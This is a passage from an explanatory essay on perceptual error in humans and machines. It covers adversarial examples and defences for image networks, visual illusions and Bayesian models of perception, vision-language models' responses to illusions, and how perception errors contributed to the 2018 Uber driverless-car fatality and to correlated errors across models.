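| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Depending on the group, 63% to 72% of people did worse with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. The share would have been about half if alignment with the picture made no difference. The effect on people was real but much weaker than on networks.

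Another condition used slightly larger changes, of up to 40 steps, and offered only wrong answers. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted animal or vegetable more often than chance in all three groups, so the changes did more than degrade the picture. This bias was clear when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled, though the evidence for this was informal and included an email survey of 13 participants.

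In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without a time limit. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, such as a vase altered towards "cat" and the same vase altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. The effect was small, and people had to pick one of the two pictures, so the result doesn't show that anyone mistook a vase for a cat.

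Guy Gaziv and colleagues found stronger effects in the same year by designing the changes with adversarially trained networks. These changes could make people misidentify detailed photographs, and extra time didn't always prevent the mistakes.

An experiment on macaques came closer to attacking a brain directly. In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues studied neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the pathway that recognises objects. They designed small changes to pictures to disturb these neurons' responses, and found the neurons about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained artificial networks under similar attacks. This undermines the idea that biological vision is immune to such changes, but it doesn't show how often a monkey would misidentify an object, because recognition draws on many neurons.

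### Nobody can search a human brain

An attacker with a network's weights can calculate the gradient for all 150,528 inputs at once. No experimenter can do this with a person. Testing one input at a time, at one trial a second, would take about 42 hours for a single step of the search. Even then, changing one input by 1/255 would have far too little effect to detect against the brain's trial-to-trial variation.

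Researchers therefore use artificial networks to design their attacks and hope that the attacks also work on people. Tests on networks show that this method can greatly underestimate how vulnerable the target is. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, an ordinary digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of digits when the attack used its own gradients, but only 40.9% when the attack came from an adversarially trained network. Someone who could test it only with the second attack would have thought it much more robust than it was.

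Elsayed and colleagues left open two explanations for why people with more time weren't fooled. Feedback between brain areas may make people fundamentally more robust than machines, or people may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to find. Nobody has measured how robust people are in the worst case, and experiments so far show only that they are at least slightly vulnerable.

### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

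The reverse test is to find pictures that a network treats as equivalent but people see as different. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues created pictures that produce nearly the same activity as a real photograph in a chosen layer of a network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pictures matched in a late layer of an ordinary network were unintelligible to people and to other networks. Pictures matched to adversarially trained networks were much easier for people to recognise.

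A network that recognises cups has to ignore changes in lighting and viewing angle. People also see some different stimuli as the same, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. The ordinary networks went wrong by ignoring the loss of nearly everything a person would need to recognise the object.

Tausani and colleagues searched for the largest change to a picture, measured at a chosen stage of processing, that still kept the response of one unit high, such as the unit for "cup". The largest changes in the pixels mainly affected brightness and contrast, while the largest changes at middle and late stages mostly affected texture and pose. Twenty-five people then tried to name the object from 12 choices.

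Pictures from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise when the change was in a deep layer, while pictures from the ordinary network became easier, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank with depth. This makes sense because the training alters pixels and doesn't directly control which differences later layers discard. The pictures weren't perfectly equivalent for the network, though, since the unit's response fell by about a third on average in the first check of the method.

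The method needs only the system's responses, not its gradients, so experimenters could in principle use it on living neurons. In simulations, it worked even when they recorded only a small fraction of the units. It could make searches of animal brains more direct, though it wouldn't give experimenters the access they have to an artificial network.

### Where defences stand

Adversarial training is still the leading defence. It adjusts the weights to minimise the largest error that any permitted change to a picture can cause, averaged over the training pictures. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so engineers usually approximate it with a ten-step search for each picture, which means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

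In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic, and attacked it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network classified 73.7% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 93.7% of the unaltered ones.

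Progress since then has been small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each set of photographs next to the best undefended network.

| Photographs | Permitted change | Defended network, attacked | Defended network, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
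|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All three leading models use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that is added to a network after adversarial training. It blocks small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to change the network's answer. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported that a different design reached 75.0% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and 95.8% on unaltered ones.

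The leaderboard has no model newer than 2024, so its scores may reflect a lack of new entries as well as the difficulty of the problem. The attacks could also miss some harmful changes, in which case the true figures would be lower.

Bunzel found that, on ImageNet, networks defended by adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. This loss would be expected if some of the ordinary networks' accuracy comes from non-robust features. But adversarial training slightly improved the accuracy of Goodfellow's network on unaltered digits. Geirhos and colleagues found that it can make networks worse at handling ordinary distortions.

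Other kinds of training may help as well. Lu and colleagues report that their infant-like training schedule made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on the pictures used to attack their network. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 pictures the network got wrong and were right on about 64% of them. If people got the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, compared with the network's 74%.

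People's errors were partly due to the pictures themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original object, and 39% of those seemed to show something else. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79% and the human estimate to 96%. The benchmark therefore overstates how far networks are from perfect, but people still have a large lead.

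Even this comparison favours people, because the attack was designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how well people would cope with equally well-designed attacks on themselves. The human sample was also tiny and consisted of researchers who knew the purpose of the test.

Larger networks alone seem unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, from how robustness grew with network size and training data, that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching people with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates a long way, and better training methods could make it obsolete.

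### Would a second look help?

A common reply, made in a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, is that these tests treat vision as a single glance, whereas people look again, move and use context. In its example, a woman thought a man in a photograph of a demonstration was carrying an assault rifle. Other people pointed out the open umbrellas in the background and suggested that he was carrying a closed one, and she agreed. The article proposes that artificial systems should also gather more information when their confidence is low, and should combine several different kinds of network.

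The article doesn't test this reply experimentally, but the studies of people give it some support. Elsayed's changes mainly affected quick answers, and people with more time generally recognised the pictures. However, more time didn't remove the small bias Veerabadran found, and it didn't always help against changes designed with adversarially trained networks. Context can also mislead people. The article suggests that the woman saw a rifle because recent news had led her to expect guns at demonstrations.

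Low confidence is also an unreliable cue to look again, because networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. Goodfellow's digit network averaged 97.6% confidence when it was wrong, so a rule to look again whenever confidence fell below 90% would have missed many of its errors. After adversarial training, its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Combining different networks may not help much, because they can make the same errors. Elsayed's changes usually fooled two networks that had not been used to design them, including one that was adversarially trained, but affected people much less.

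Movement should help against an attack designed for one fixed picture, because a new angle or distance spoils the alignment between the attacker's changes and the network's weights. But an attacker who expects movement can search for changes that work across many views. Elsayed and colleagues describe a picture of a cat that a network labelled as a computer even after geometric transformations, and a printed patch that made networks label a scene as a toaster from several viewpoints. Both contained features that looked like the target object to people too. Movement may therefore force an attacker to use changes that people can notice, even if it doesn't protect the network.

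## What do illusions show about the reliability of a perceiving system?

An adversarial example can fool a network whose parts are all working. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) called this kind of mistake an error of conclusion. The machine follows its design but still produces a false statement. In an error of functioning, by contrast, a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a flipped bit, makes the machine depart from its design.

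Turing was replying to the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. Abstract machines by definition never break down, so they cannot make errors of functioning. But a machine that draws general rules from particular cases must sometimes draw a wrong one. People do the same. Turing's example was that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. The children decide this because they have met too few people, not because anything is wrong with their brains.

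An illusion is a wrong conclusion about what is being perceived. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but the one whose ends branch outwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads. The viewer's eyes and neurons are responding normally, and the illusion persists after the viewer measures the lines. Because most people err in the same direction, averaging their answers would not remove the error.

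Turing added that an error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. The checker-shadow illusion, a drawing of a chequered board with a shadow across it, shows why this matters. A pale square in the shadow and a dark square outside it are the same shade of grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. Someone judging by eye will be wrong about which ink the printer used but right about the colours of the board in the scene.

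### Why a perceiver has to guess

Turing had already linked mistakes to intelligence in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, given to the London Mathematical Society. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains, he was referring to theorems that show no mechanical procedure can correctly settle every mathematical question. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. Turing thought it fairer to let the machine guess and occasionally be wrong, as mathematicians are. In a later talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that the risk of mistakes comes with the ability to find entirely new methods.

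Those theorems are about mathematics, so they don't show that a perceiver has to make mistakes. The simpler argument for perception is that different scenes can produce the same image. The light that reaches the eye from a sheet of paper depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. A white sheet that reflects 80% of 250 units of light sends back 200 units, and so does a dark grey sheet that reflects 20% of 1,000 units. No eye or camera can tell the two apart from those 200 units alone. Similarly, an adult 1.8 metres tall who is 20 metres away takes up as much of the view as a child 0.9 metres tall who is 10 metres away.

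When different scenes fit the same view, a perceiver can choose between them only by assuming something about the world, such as that light usually comes from above. Any such assumption will be wrong in some scenes. The inside of a hollow mask, for instance, usually looks like an ordinary face that bulges outwards. Suppose a view fits a face and a hollow mask equally well, and one such view in 10,000 comes from a mask. A perceiver that always answers "face" will be wrong once in 10,000 views, while one that always answers "mask" will be wrong the other 9,999 times. Looking from another angle can help, but many people who walk past a hollow mask still see a face, which seems to turn and follow them.

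A perceiver could avoid error by listing every scene that fits the image, just as Turing's machine avoids error by giving no answer. But the list would be little use to an animal that has to decide whether to jump.

### Perception as inference

In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain works out the most likely cause of what the senses report. Bayesian models express this idea mathematically by combining a prior with a likelihood. The prior gives the probability of each state of the world before the perceiver looks, and the likelihood gives the probability of the sensory measurement in each of those states. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result gives the probability of each state after looking.

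Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson applied this method to motion in 2002. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, they assumed that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones, since most objects are still or nearly so. Their prior was a bell curve centred on a speed of zero. If the prior has variance P and a measurement m has noise of variance M, the best estimate of the speed is

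m × P/(P + M).

With P = 1 and a measurement of 10, the estimate is 8 when the measurement is fairly precise (M = 0.25) and 5 when it is noisier (M = 1). The less reliable the measurement, the more the estimate depends on the prior and the slower the object seems.

A faint pattern gives the eye a noisier measurement than a bold one, so it should look slower. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* reports that most studies have found this effect, using simple stripes, colours and a simulated view from a car. Fog is a popular but poor example. In 1998, Robert Snowden and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator went faster as the scene became foggier, as if they thought they were going more slowly, but the simulated fog faded the whole scene equally. In 2012, Paolo Pretto and colleagues used more realistic fog, which thickens with distance, and drivers overestimated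 their speed and slowed down. Real fog hides the distant scenery, which moves slowly across the view, and leaves the nearby road, which moves quickly, fairly clear.

The Bayesian estimate is biased towards zero, but its average squared error is smaller than that of the measurement. As a less extreme example, suppose that P and M are both 100. The estimate is again half the measurement, but a speed of 10 is now ordinary.

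| True speed | Average squared error of the measurement | Average squared error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 125 |
| 30 | 100 | 250 |
| All speeds, weighted by the prior | 100 | 50 |

The estimate is more accurate than the raw measurement for objects slower than about 17, which make up 92% of objects under this prior, and less accurate for the fastest 8%. The prior therefore improves the average case but makes the worst case worse, and a pedestrian most needs to judge speed correctly when an object is fast and the light is poor.

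The same prior also affects perceived direction. Suppose a line tilted at 45 degrees moves to the right at a speed of 10 behind a small round hole that hides its ends. The view would be the same if the line were moving at right angles to its length at a speed of about 7. People generally see this second movement, which is the slowest one that fits the view. Weiss and colleagues showed that their single assumption could account for this and several other motion illusions. They concluded that many motion illusions are "not the result of sloppy computation", and *Visual aftereffects and sensory nonlinearities from a single statistical framework* quotes this with approval.

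### Can a prior explain anything?

A common objection is that researchers can choose a prior after they have seen the illusion. If people see a speed of 10 as 8, a modeller can set the measurement variance to a quarter of the prior variance, and if they see it as 2, to four times the prior variance. Some choice of variances fits any perceived speed between 0 and 10, so one such illusion can't test the theory.

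Researchers can get around this by estimating the noise separately. In 2006, Alan Stocker and Simoncelli estimated it from how much people's judgements of the same speed varied from trial to trial. They found a preference for slow speeds, though the prior they inferred fell off more gradually at high speeds than a bell curve does. Researchers can also test whether a prior from one setting works in another. Goldreich and Tong (2013), in *Prediction, Postdiction, and Perceptual Length Contraction*, applied a low-speed prior to touch. When someone taps the skin in quick succession at two places, the taps can seem to hop along the skin between them. Two taps 10 centimetres apart and a twentieth of a second apart imply movement at 2 metres a second. A prior against such speeds draws the apparent positions together, more strongly when the interval is shorter. *A Bayesian Model of Perceived Head-Centered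 Velocity during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movement* uses a similar prior to explain illusions that occur when the eyes follow a moving object.

In 2011, Grigorios Sotiropoulos and colleagues tried to change the prior itself. They showed people fast movements over several days, and people's judgements of ambiguous motion then shifted as expected if their prior had moved towards faster speeds. This is better evidence than a model's good fit to data, because the researchers caused the change.

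The slow-speed prior, which is centred on zero, doesn't explain why fast-moving patterns can look faster at low contrast, as Peter Thompson and colleagues found in 2006. *But Still It Moves* also disputes that the prior causes the usual bias, in which low-contrast patterns look slower. It describes MotionNet, an artificial network that estimates the speed and direction of moving images and shares this human bias. The bias came from the relationship between speed and contrast in natural images, and the network didn't need to learn that slow movements are common. A Bayesian can treat this relationship as another kind of prior, but then the 2002 model correctly predicted the illusion from a wrong assumption.

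### The size-weight illusion

Some illusions are the opposite of what a simple Bayesian model predicts. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one usually feels heavier. Suppose both weigh 1 kilogram, but a person judging by size expects the large one to weigh 2 kilograms and the small one 0.5. An estimate halfway between expectation and measurement would be 1.5 kilograms for the large object and 0.75 for the small one, so the large one would feel heavier. In 2000, Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner found that after several lifts people applied the right fingertip force to both objects, but the small one still felt heavier.

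In 2016, Megan Peters and colleagues offered a Bayesian explanation based on density. Their model compares several possible relationships between the densities of the two objects, including that the small one is much denser, and can yield the estimate that the small one is heavier. Members of the same group had measured everyday objects the year before and found that smaller ones do tend to be denser, so the prior does not seem to have been invented to save the theory. The explanation is therefore plausible, but its prediction depends heavily on which assumption the modeller attributes to the brain.

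### Illusions from the machinery

Other illusions may come from limits in the brain's wiring. The rotating snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured discs that seem to turn, especially when the viewer's eyes move. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity in Arrays*, explain it with standard motion detectors, which compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier.

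The important step is that each detector's output levels off before the outputs are added. Suppose one detector signals rightward motion with a strength of 9, and three others signal leftward motion with a strength of 3 each. The total is zero, so nothing should seem to move. If no detector can signal more than 5, the rightward signal shrinks to 5 while the leftward ones still add up to 9, and the picture seems to drift left. The model has no adjustable numbers, yet it predicts which shades of grey produce the strongest illusion and which ones reverse it.

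These detectors are working normally, so this is still an error of conclusion, but it doesn't require any belief about the world. One reply is that such limits may be a sensible use of scarce resources. *Visual aftereffects and sensory nonlinearities from a single statistical framework* argues that levelling off and adaptation help the brain to represent the signals it meets most often, but lead to an error just after a sudden change, as when someone looks away from a waterfall and the rocks beside it seem to rise. This reply works for some limits but need not apply to all of them. Weiss and colleagues claimed only that many motion illusions are optimal, and a detector could level off simply because a neuron can't fire any faster.

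### Networks that see still pictures move

Researchers can test these explanations with artificial networks, because they control what the networks learn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) used PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. They trained it on scenes filmed by a moving viewer, not on illusions or human descriptions of them, and then gave it the rotating snakes. The frames it predicted showed the discs turning in the direction people see, while similar pictures that look still to people produced no such motion.

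*Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep neural networks* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 1,500 images. The network separated motion illusions from other pictures, but it also predicted motion in parts of some ordinary photographs and paintings that look still to people. When the researchers made repeating patterns from those parts, people saw some of the patterns move. A model that leads to new illusions supports a theory more strongly than one that only reproduces a famous illusion.

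In a further test in 2023, Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten copies of PredNet on the same videos, and only some reproduced the rotating snakes illusion. None predicted motion in grey versions of the pattern, though people see those move too. Learning to predict video can therefore produce the illusion, but not reliably, and the process probably differs from the one in the brain.

Other kinds of network share other illusions with humans. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists brightness illusions in image generators and in networks adapted to natural images, and the hollow-face illusion in a network designed to recover a three-dimensional scene from a picture.

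### Illusions that aren't there

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are harder to interpret because their training data includes the famous illusions and their explanations. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested eight of them on ten illusions and on pictures that only resembled illusions. One showed the Müller-Lyer arrows with lines of obviously different lengths, and another showed an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The three leading models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro) treated most of these pictures as illusions, for example by answering that the lines only seemed to differ. They did the same with some very simple drawings that Ullman included as controls.

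The test was small, but Sun, Li and colleagues (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026), using a much larger set of pictures, found the same weakness in newer models. They started with 27 classic illusions, such as those in which two lines or two greys look different but are the same. They then altered the pictures so that the lines or greys really differed. As controls, they used pictures without the surrounding pattern that causes the illusion. They asked each model whether the two things were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and gave it credit only if both answers were right.

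| Model | Illusion, no real difference | Illusion, real difference | Control, no real difference | Control, real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |
| A program that always gives the textbook answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On the illusions, GPT-5 behaved almost like the program in the last row. Some of the real differences were too small for people to notice reliably, but that can't be the main reason GPT-5 missed them, because it detected about half of them when the illusion's pattern was absent. Averaging the first two columns would have hidden this problem, because all three models average about 48%.

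Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points when the sizes really differed and fell by 84 points when they were the same. Sun and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model can see the difference when it stops relying on memory. But average accuracy across the two cases fell by 10 points, so the instruction may mostly have replaced one default answer with another.

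*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) distinguishes questions about what is true from questions about what appears to be true. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When he asked a factual question, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When he told it that the lines were equal and asked which looked longer, it gave the illusory answer 87% of the time with its reasoning mode on.

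That question encourages picking a line, so Watanabe also reversed the patterns that cause the illusions. The model's answers usually changed with the pattern, which would not happen if it just preferred the word "top". Of the answers that named a side, 85% named the one people would be expected to pick. By this and a similar test, Sonnet responded to the picture itself in 16 of the 25 illusions.

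In others, it seemed to respond only to the type of figure. People see no triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose notched discs face outwards, but both models nearly always reported one. Watanabe didn't test people on his drawings, and he acknowledges that even the 16 successes may come from learning how people describe such pictures.

Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs of illusions in everyday scenes to avoid the textbook figures. One showed a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and even the best models had trouble telling that the convertible wasn't real. Without their reasoning modes, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. The researchers kept only photographs that had misled three human viewers at first, so these scores don't show that the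 models see worse than people. But the models' mistakes were often unlike people's. When the models were just asked to describe a photograph, their answers favoured neither the illusion nor the truth about 30% to 60% of the time, mostly because they left out the misleading part.

### What a shared illusion says about mechanism

If a machine and a person report the same illusion, they may have learned the same assumption, they may have similar limits, or the machine may have read what people say. PredNet's case rules out only the last of these explanations. The rotating snakes illusion appears both in some networks that predict video and in Bach and Atala-Gérard's simple detectors, which neither predict nor learn, so different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. Better evidence comes from changing the picture and checking whether the illusion grows, shrinks or reverses in both systems.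 The detectors passed a test of this kind that varied the shades of grey, but the retrained copies of PredNet failed one.

The mistakes that Ullman found also have a Bayesian interpretation. In a model's training data, almost every picture that resembles the Müller-Lyer figure probably has equal lines, so "equal" is a reasonable first guess. Suppose the odds in favour of equal lines are 99 to 1, but the picture shows a difference that is 10,000 times more likely if the lines are unequal. The odds should then become about 100 to 1 in favour of unequal lines. A model that still answers "equal" has a sensible prior but gives far too little weight to the picture. People who see the ordinary illusion still notice a large difference at once.

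A machine that doesn't share an illusion isn't necessarily more reliable. A program that compares the brightness of pixels will never be fooled by the checker shadow, but it will also treat white paper in the shade and dark grey paper in the sun as the same colour if they reflect the same amount of light.

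## What does perceptual error imply for a machine that acts on what it sees?

A driverless car that mistakes a lorry for a bus will probably do no harm, because it has to keep its distance from either. The error rate in perception is therefore different from the failure rate in action. Suppose a car mislabels one object in 1,000. In one in 100 of those cases, the mistake affects what the car should do, and one in 10 of those ends in a collision. The car then hits one object in a million because of a wrong label. A car can also label every object correctly and still fail, for example by misjudging where a cyclist is going.

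### From a wrong label to a collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental driverless car run by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's system recorded no sensor failures. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The table lists the labels and predictions that followed, most of them based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

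| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Next lane and staying still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
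| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes partly to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The wrong labels mattered more because the software discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed and predicted her path afresh. It was programmed to predict that a vehicle or bicycle would normally follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. As she walked towards the car's lane, the software kept measuring her position but did not predict that she would enter the lane.

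Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a stop from 44 miles an hour takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software labelled the object a "bicycle" and predicted that it would travel along the next lane.

Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software would check the hazard or the human operator would take over. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the pause, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown instead of hard braking. That was the case here, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, braking at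 the permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut this to about 18 miles an hour, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off while it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well Volvo's system would have worked. That system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, hardly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome came from braking at once, which gave her time to walk clear.

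After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### How much do repeated looks help?

A car's sensors scan the road many times a second, so a single miss may not matter. If a detector misses an object 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses the object in all of n scans is 0.1ⁿ. But suppose it always misses 1% of objects, such as people in unusual costumes, and independently misses each of the others in 9.1% of scans. It still misses about 10% of objects in a single scan, but the probability that it misses an object in all n scans is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091ⁿ, which stays above 1% however large n is.

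| Looks | Missed every time, independent errors | Missed every time, 1% of objects invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0000% |

Taking five looks reduces the first detector's misses by a factor of 10,000 and the second's by a factor of 10, but a test on single photographs doesn't show this difference.

In Tempe, the errors varied from one observation to the next, and combining observations can correct errors of that kind. The object's successive positions would have shown that it was moving across the road, whatever its label. But the software started again with each new label, so it lost the benefit of the earlier positions.

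Each extra look also adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that chance is 1% per look at an empty road. If a car looks five times and brakes after any detection, it will brake for nothing 4.9% of the time. If it brakes only after three detections, false alarms fall to 0.001%, but the chance of missing a real object rises from 0.001% to 0.86%, even if the errors are independent. Uber's one-second pause was an extreme response to this problem because it removed false alarms by using up most of the time left to brake.

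A second sensor raises the same question of independence. If each of two sensors misses an object with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, they both miss it with probability

p² + rp(1 − p).

If two sensors each miss 1% of objects and their errors are independent, both will miss the same object in one case out of 10,000. A correlation of just 0.1 between their errors raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less than it affects a camera, and radar is less affected by fog than either. Heavy rain can degrade all three. Using different sensors also doesn't protect against a fault in the program that receives all their measurements. In the Uber crash, for example, the radar and lidar both detected the woman the car hit.

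### Errors that copies share

All of Uber's test Volvos ran the same software as the car that crashed. They had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers reach a confusing new road layout, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. About 10 of them will misread it, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 cars all run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the program misreads the layout in every car. The average number of errors is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 cars go wrong and a 99% chance that none do.

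Using the same software in every car also has an advantage, because one correction can reach them all, whereas human drivers have to learn separately. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. But a correction isn't always right the first time, and the school district reported that some of the incidents happened after an earlier software change.

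Using programs from different companies should help, but only if their errors differ. The largest tests of this concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

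Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This limits how well one good model can check another. When a model graded other models' answers, it marked some wrong answers as right because it had made the same mistake.

Part of this agreement may have other causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would also agree more often than chance predicts, but Kim and colleagues did not test people on these questions. Errors in the answer key may also contribute. A 2024 check by other researchers estimated that about 6% of the questions in the test used in the first comparison contain errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake,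 and this would happen most often with accurate models. But a faulty key can't explain the whole pattern, because accurate models also erred more alike when Kim and colleagues compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with their own ratings.

A simulation with the same applicants shows how shared judgements can leave some people without any interviews. If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each simulated firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably weak candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, so shared errors explain only part of the gap.

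Direct comparisons suggest that people vary more than models. Wenger and Kenett (2025, cited by Kim and colleagues) found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. In the error-consistency tests, the errors of standard image-recognition networks were also more alike than people's. Neither result concerns driving, and drivers share weaknesses too. If one driver fails to see a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the driver behind may well fail for the same reason.

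### Knowing when not to answer

A perceptual error does less harm if the system signals that it may be wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated detector is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 judgements, 950 with 99% confidence and 50 with 60%. If it is calibrated, it will make about 9.5 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. By abstaining on the 50 doubtful cases, it avoids about two-thirds of its errors and gives up only 5% of its answers. But calibration alone doesn't make this possible. A detector that always gives 97% confidence and is right 97% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence never indicates when to slow down.

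In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern image-recognition networks were generally overconfident, with confidence typically exceeding accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Dividing a network's scores by a single well-chosen number before turning them into probabilities corrected most of this. But in 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that networks corrected on clear images became overconfident again as the images got worse, which is when a car most needs a warning. Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that several newer designs, including vision transformers, were well calibrated and stayed better calibrated on distorted images than earlier networks.

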